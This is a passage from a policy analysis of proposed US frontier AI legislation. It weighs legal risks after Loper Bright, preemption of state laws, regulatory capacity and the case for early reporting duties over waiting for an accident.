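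The wording of the statute made a much bigger difference. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases where the court decided Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 where it found the statute clear. A speaker at the same event as the Justice Department lawyer said that a general power to make rules may not be enough to earn deference. So Congress could protect a new AI regulator fairly well by stating which decisions belong to it, such as how to define an unacceptable risk. *Loper Bright* is a greater threat to regulators who try to stretch an old law to cover AI.

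Companies could also challenge reporting duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that a court could have struck down the new federal duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act but left its override of state laws in place, because nothing in the bill tied the two together. The three December bills largely avoid this danger by letting stronger state laws survive, but it would return if the sponsors agreed to preempt those laws in exchange for votes.

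Organised opposition will probably have more money by the time the rules are being written. Hashim and colleagues cite their newsletter's investigation, which found that AI-related campaign spending in 2028 would far exceed that of the 2026 midterms. Some of that money will support regulation, but the SAFE AI Act's 18 months would run through the whole 2028 campaign, so candidates could promise to delay the rules before they applied.

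### What could make it faster

There are few companies to regulate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. The FAA oversees about 1,600 manufacturers and has to delegate much of its checking. A new AI office could begin with a few dozen specialists, although it would have to compete with the developers to hire them. If Congress set a lower threshold, the rules would cover more companies and the advantage of small numbers would shrink. The EU's first requests for information went to more than 30 companies.

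Much of the legal text exists too. ARI counted three states with laws on safety frameworks in August 2026, and noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published proposals for a federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft in Congress had taken many of its provisions from California, New York and Illinois. Borrowing from state laws saves drafting time and means that companies will already have staff and procedures for complying.

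State laws give companies another reason to negotiate, because each new one may differ from the last. New York's rulemaking office could add to that pressure from January 2027. But this gives companies little reason to negotiate over the December bills, because those bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

The record gives little reason to expect strong rules in time without a disaster. All five of the fast American laws followed deaths or injuries. Even if Congress acts before people are harmed, the SAFE AI Act's main duties would start to apply about four model generations from now, or within two on the fast path.

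A country that waits for its first serious AI accident before passing rules might also act too late. The FDA recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir in 1937, and Congress then had time to prevent another case. But nobody could recover a model whose weights had spread across the internet, and some of the harms researchers fear, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill far more people before a legislature met.

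One argument for waiting is that regulators have required the wrong thing before, as NHTSA did with the seat belt interlock and with an airbag test that didn't account for children. Regulators could make similar mistakes with an early AI standard, for instance by requiring tests that miss the dangers later models actually pose. Companies would then spend money on the wrong precautions, and people who had seen the rule fail might oppose a better one.

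Waiting for more evidence is a strong argument against setting detailed performance standards in 2027, and the EU's delay of its high-risk rules supports it. The argument is much weaker against reporting duties, access for government testers and emergency powers, because these don't require knowing in advance which danger matters most. Reports and tests would also produce the evidence people are waiting for.
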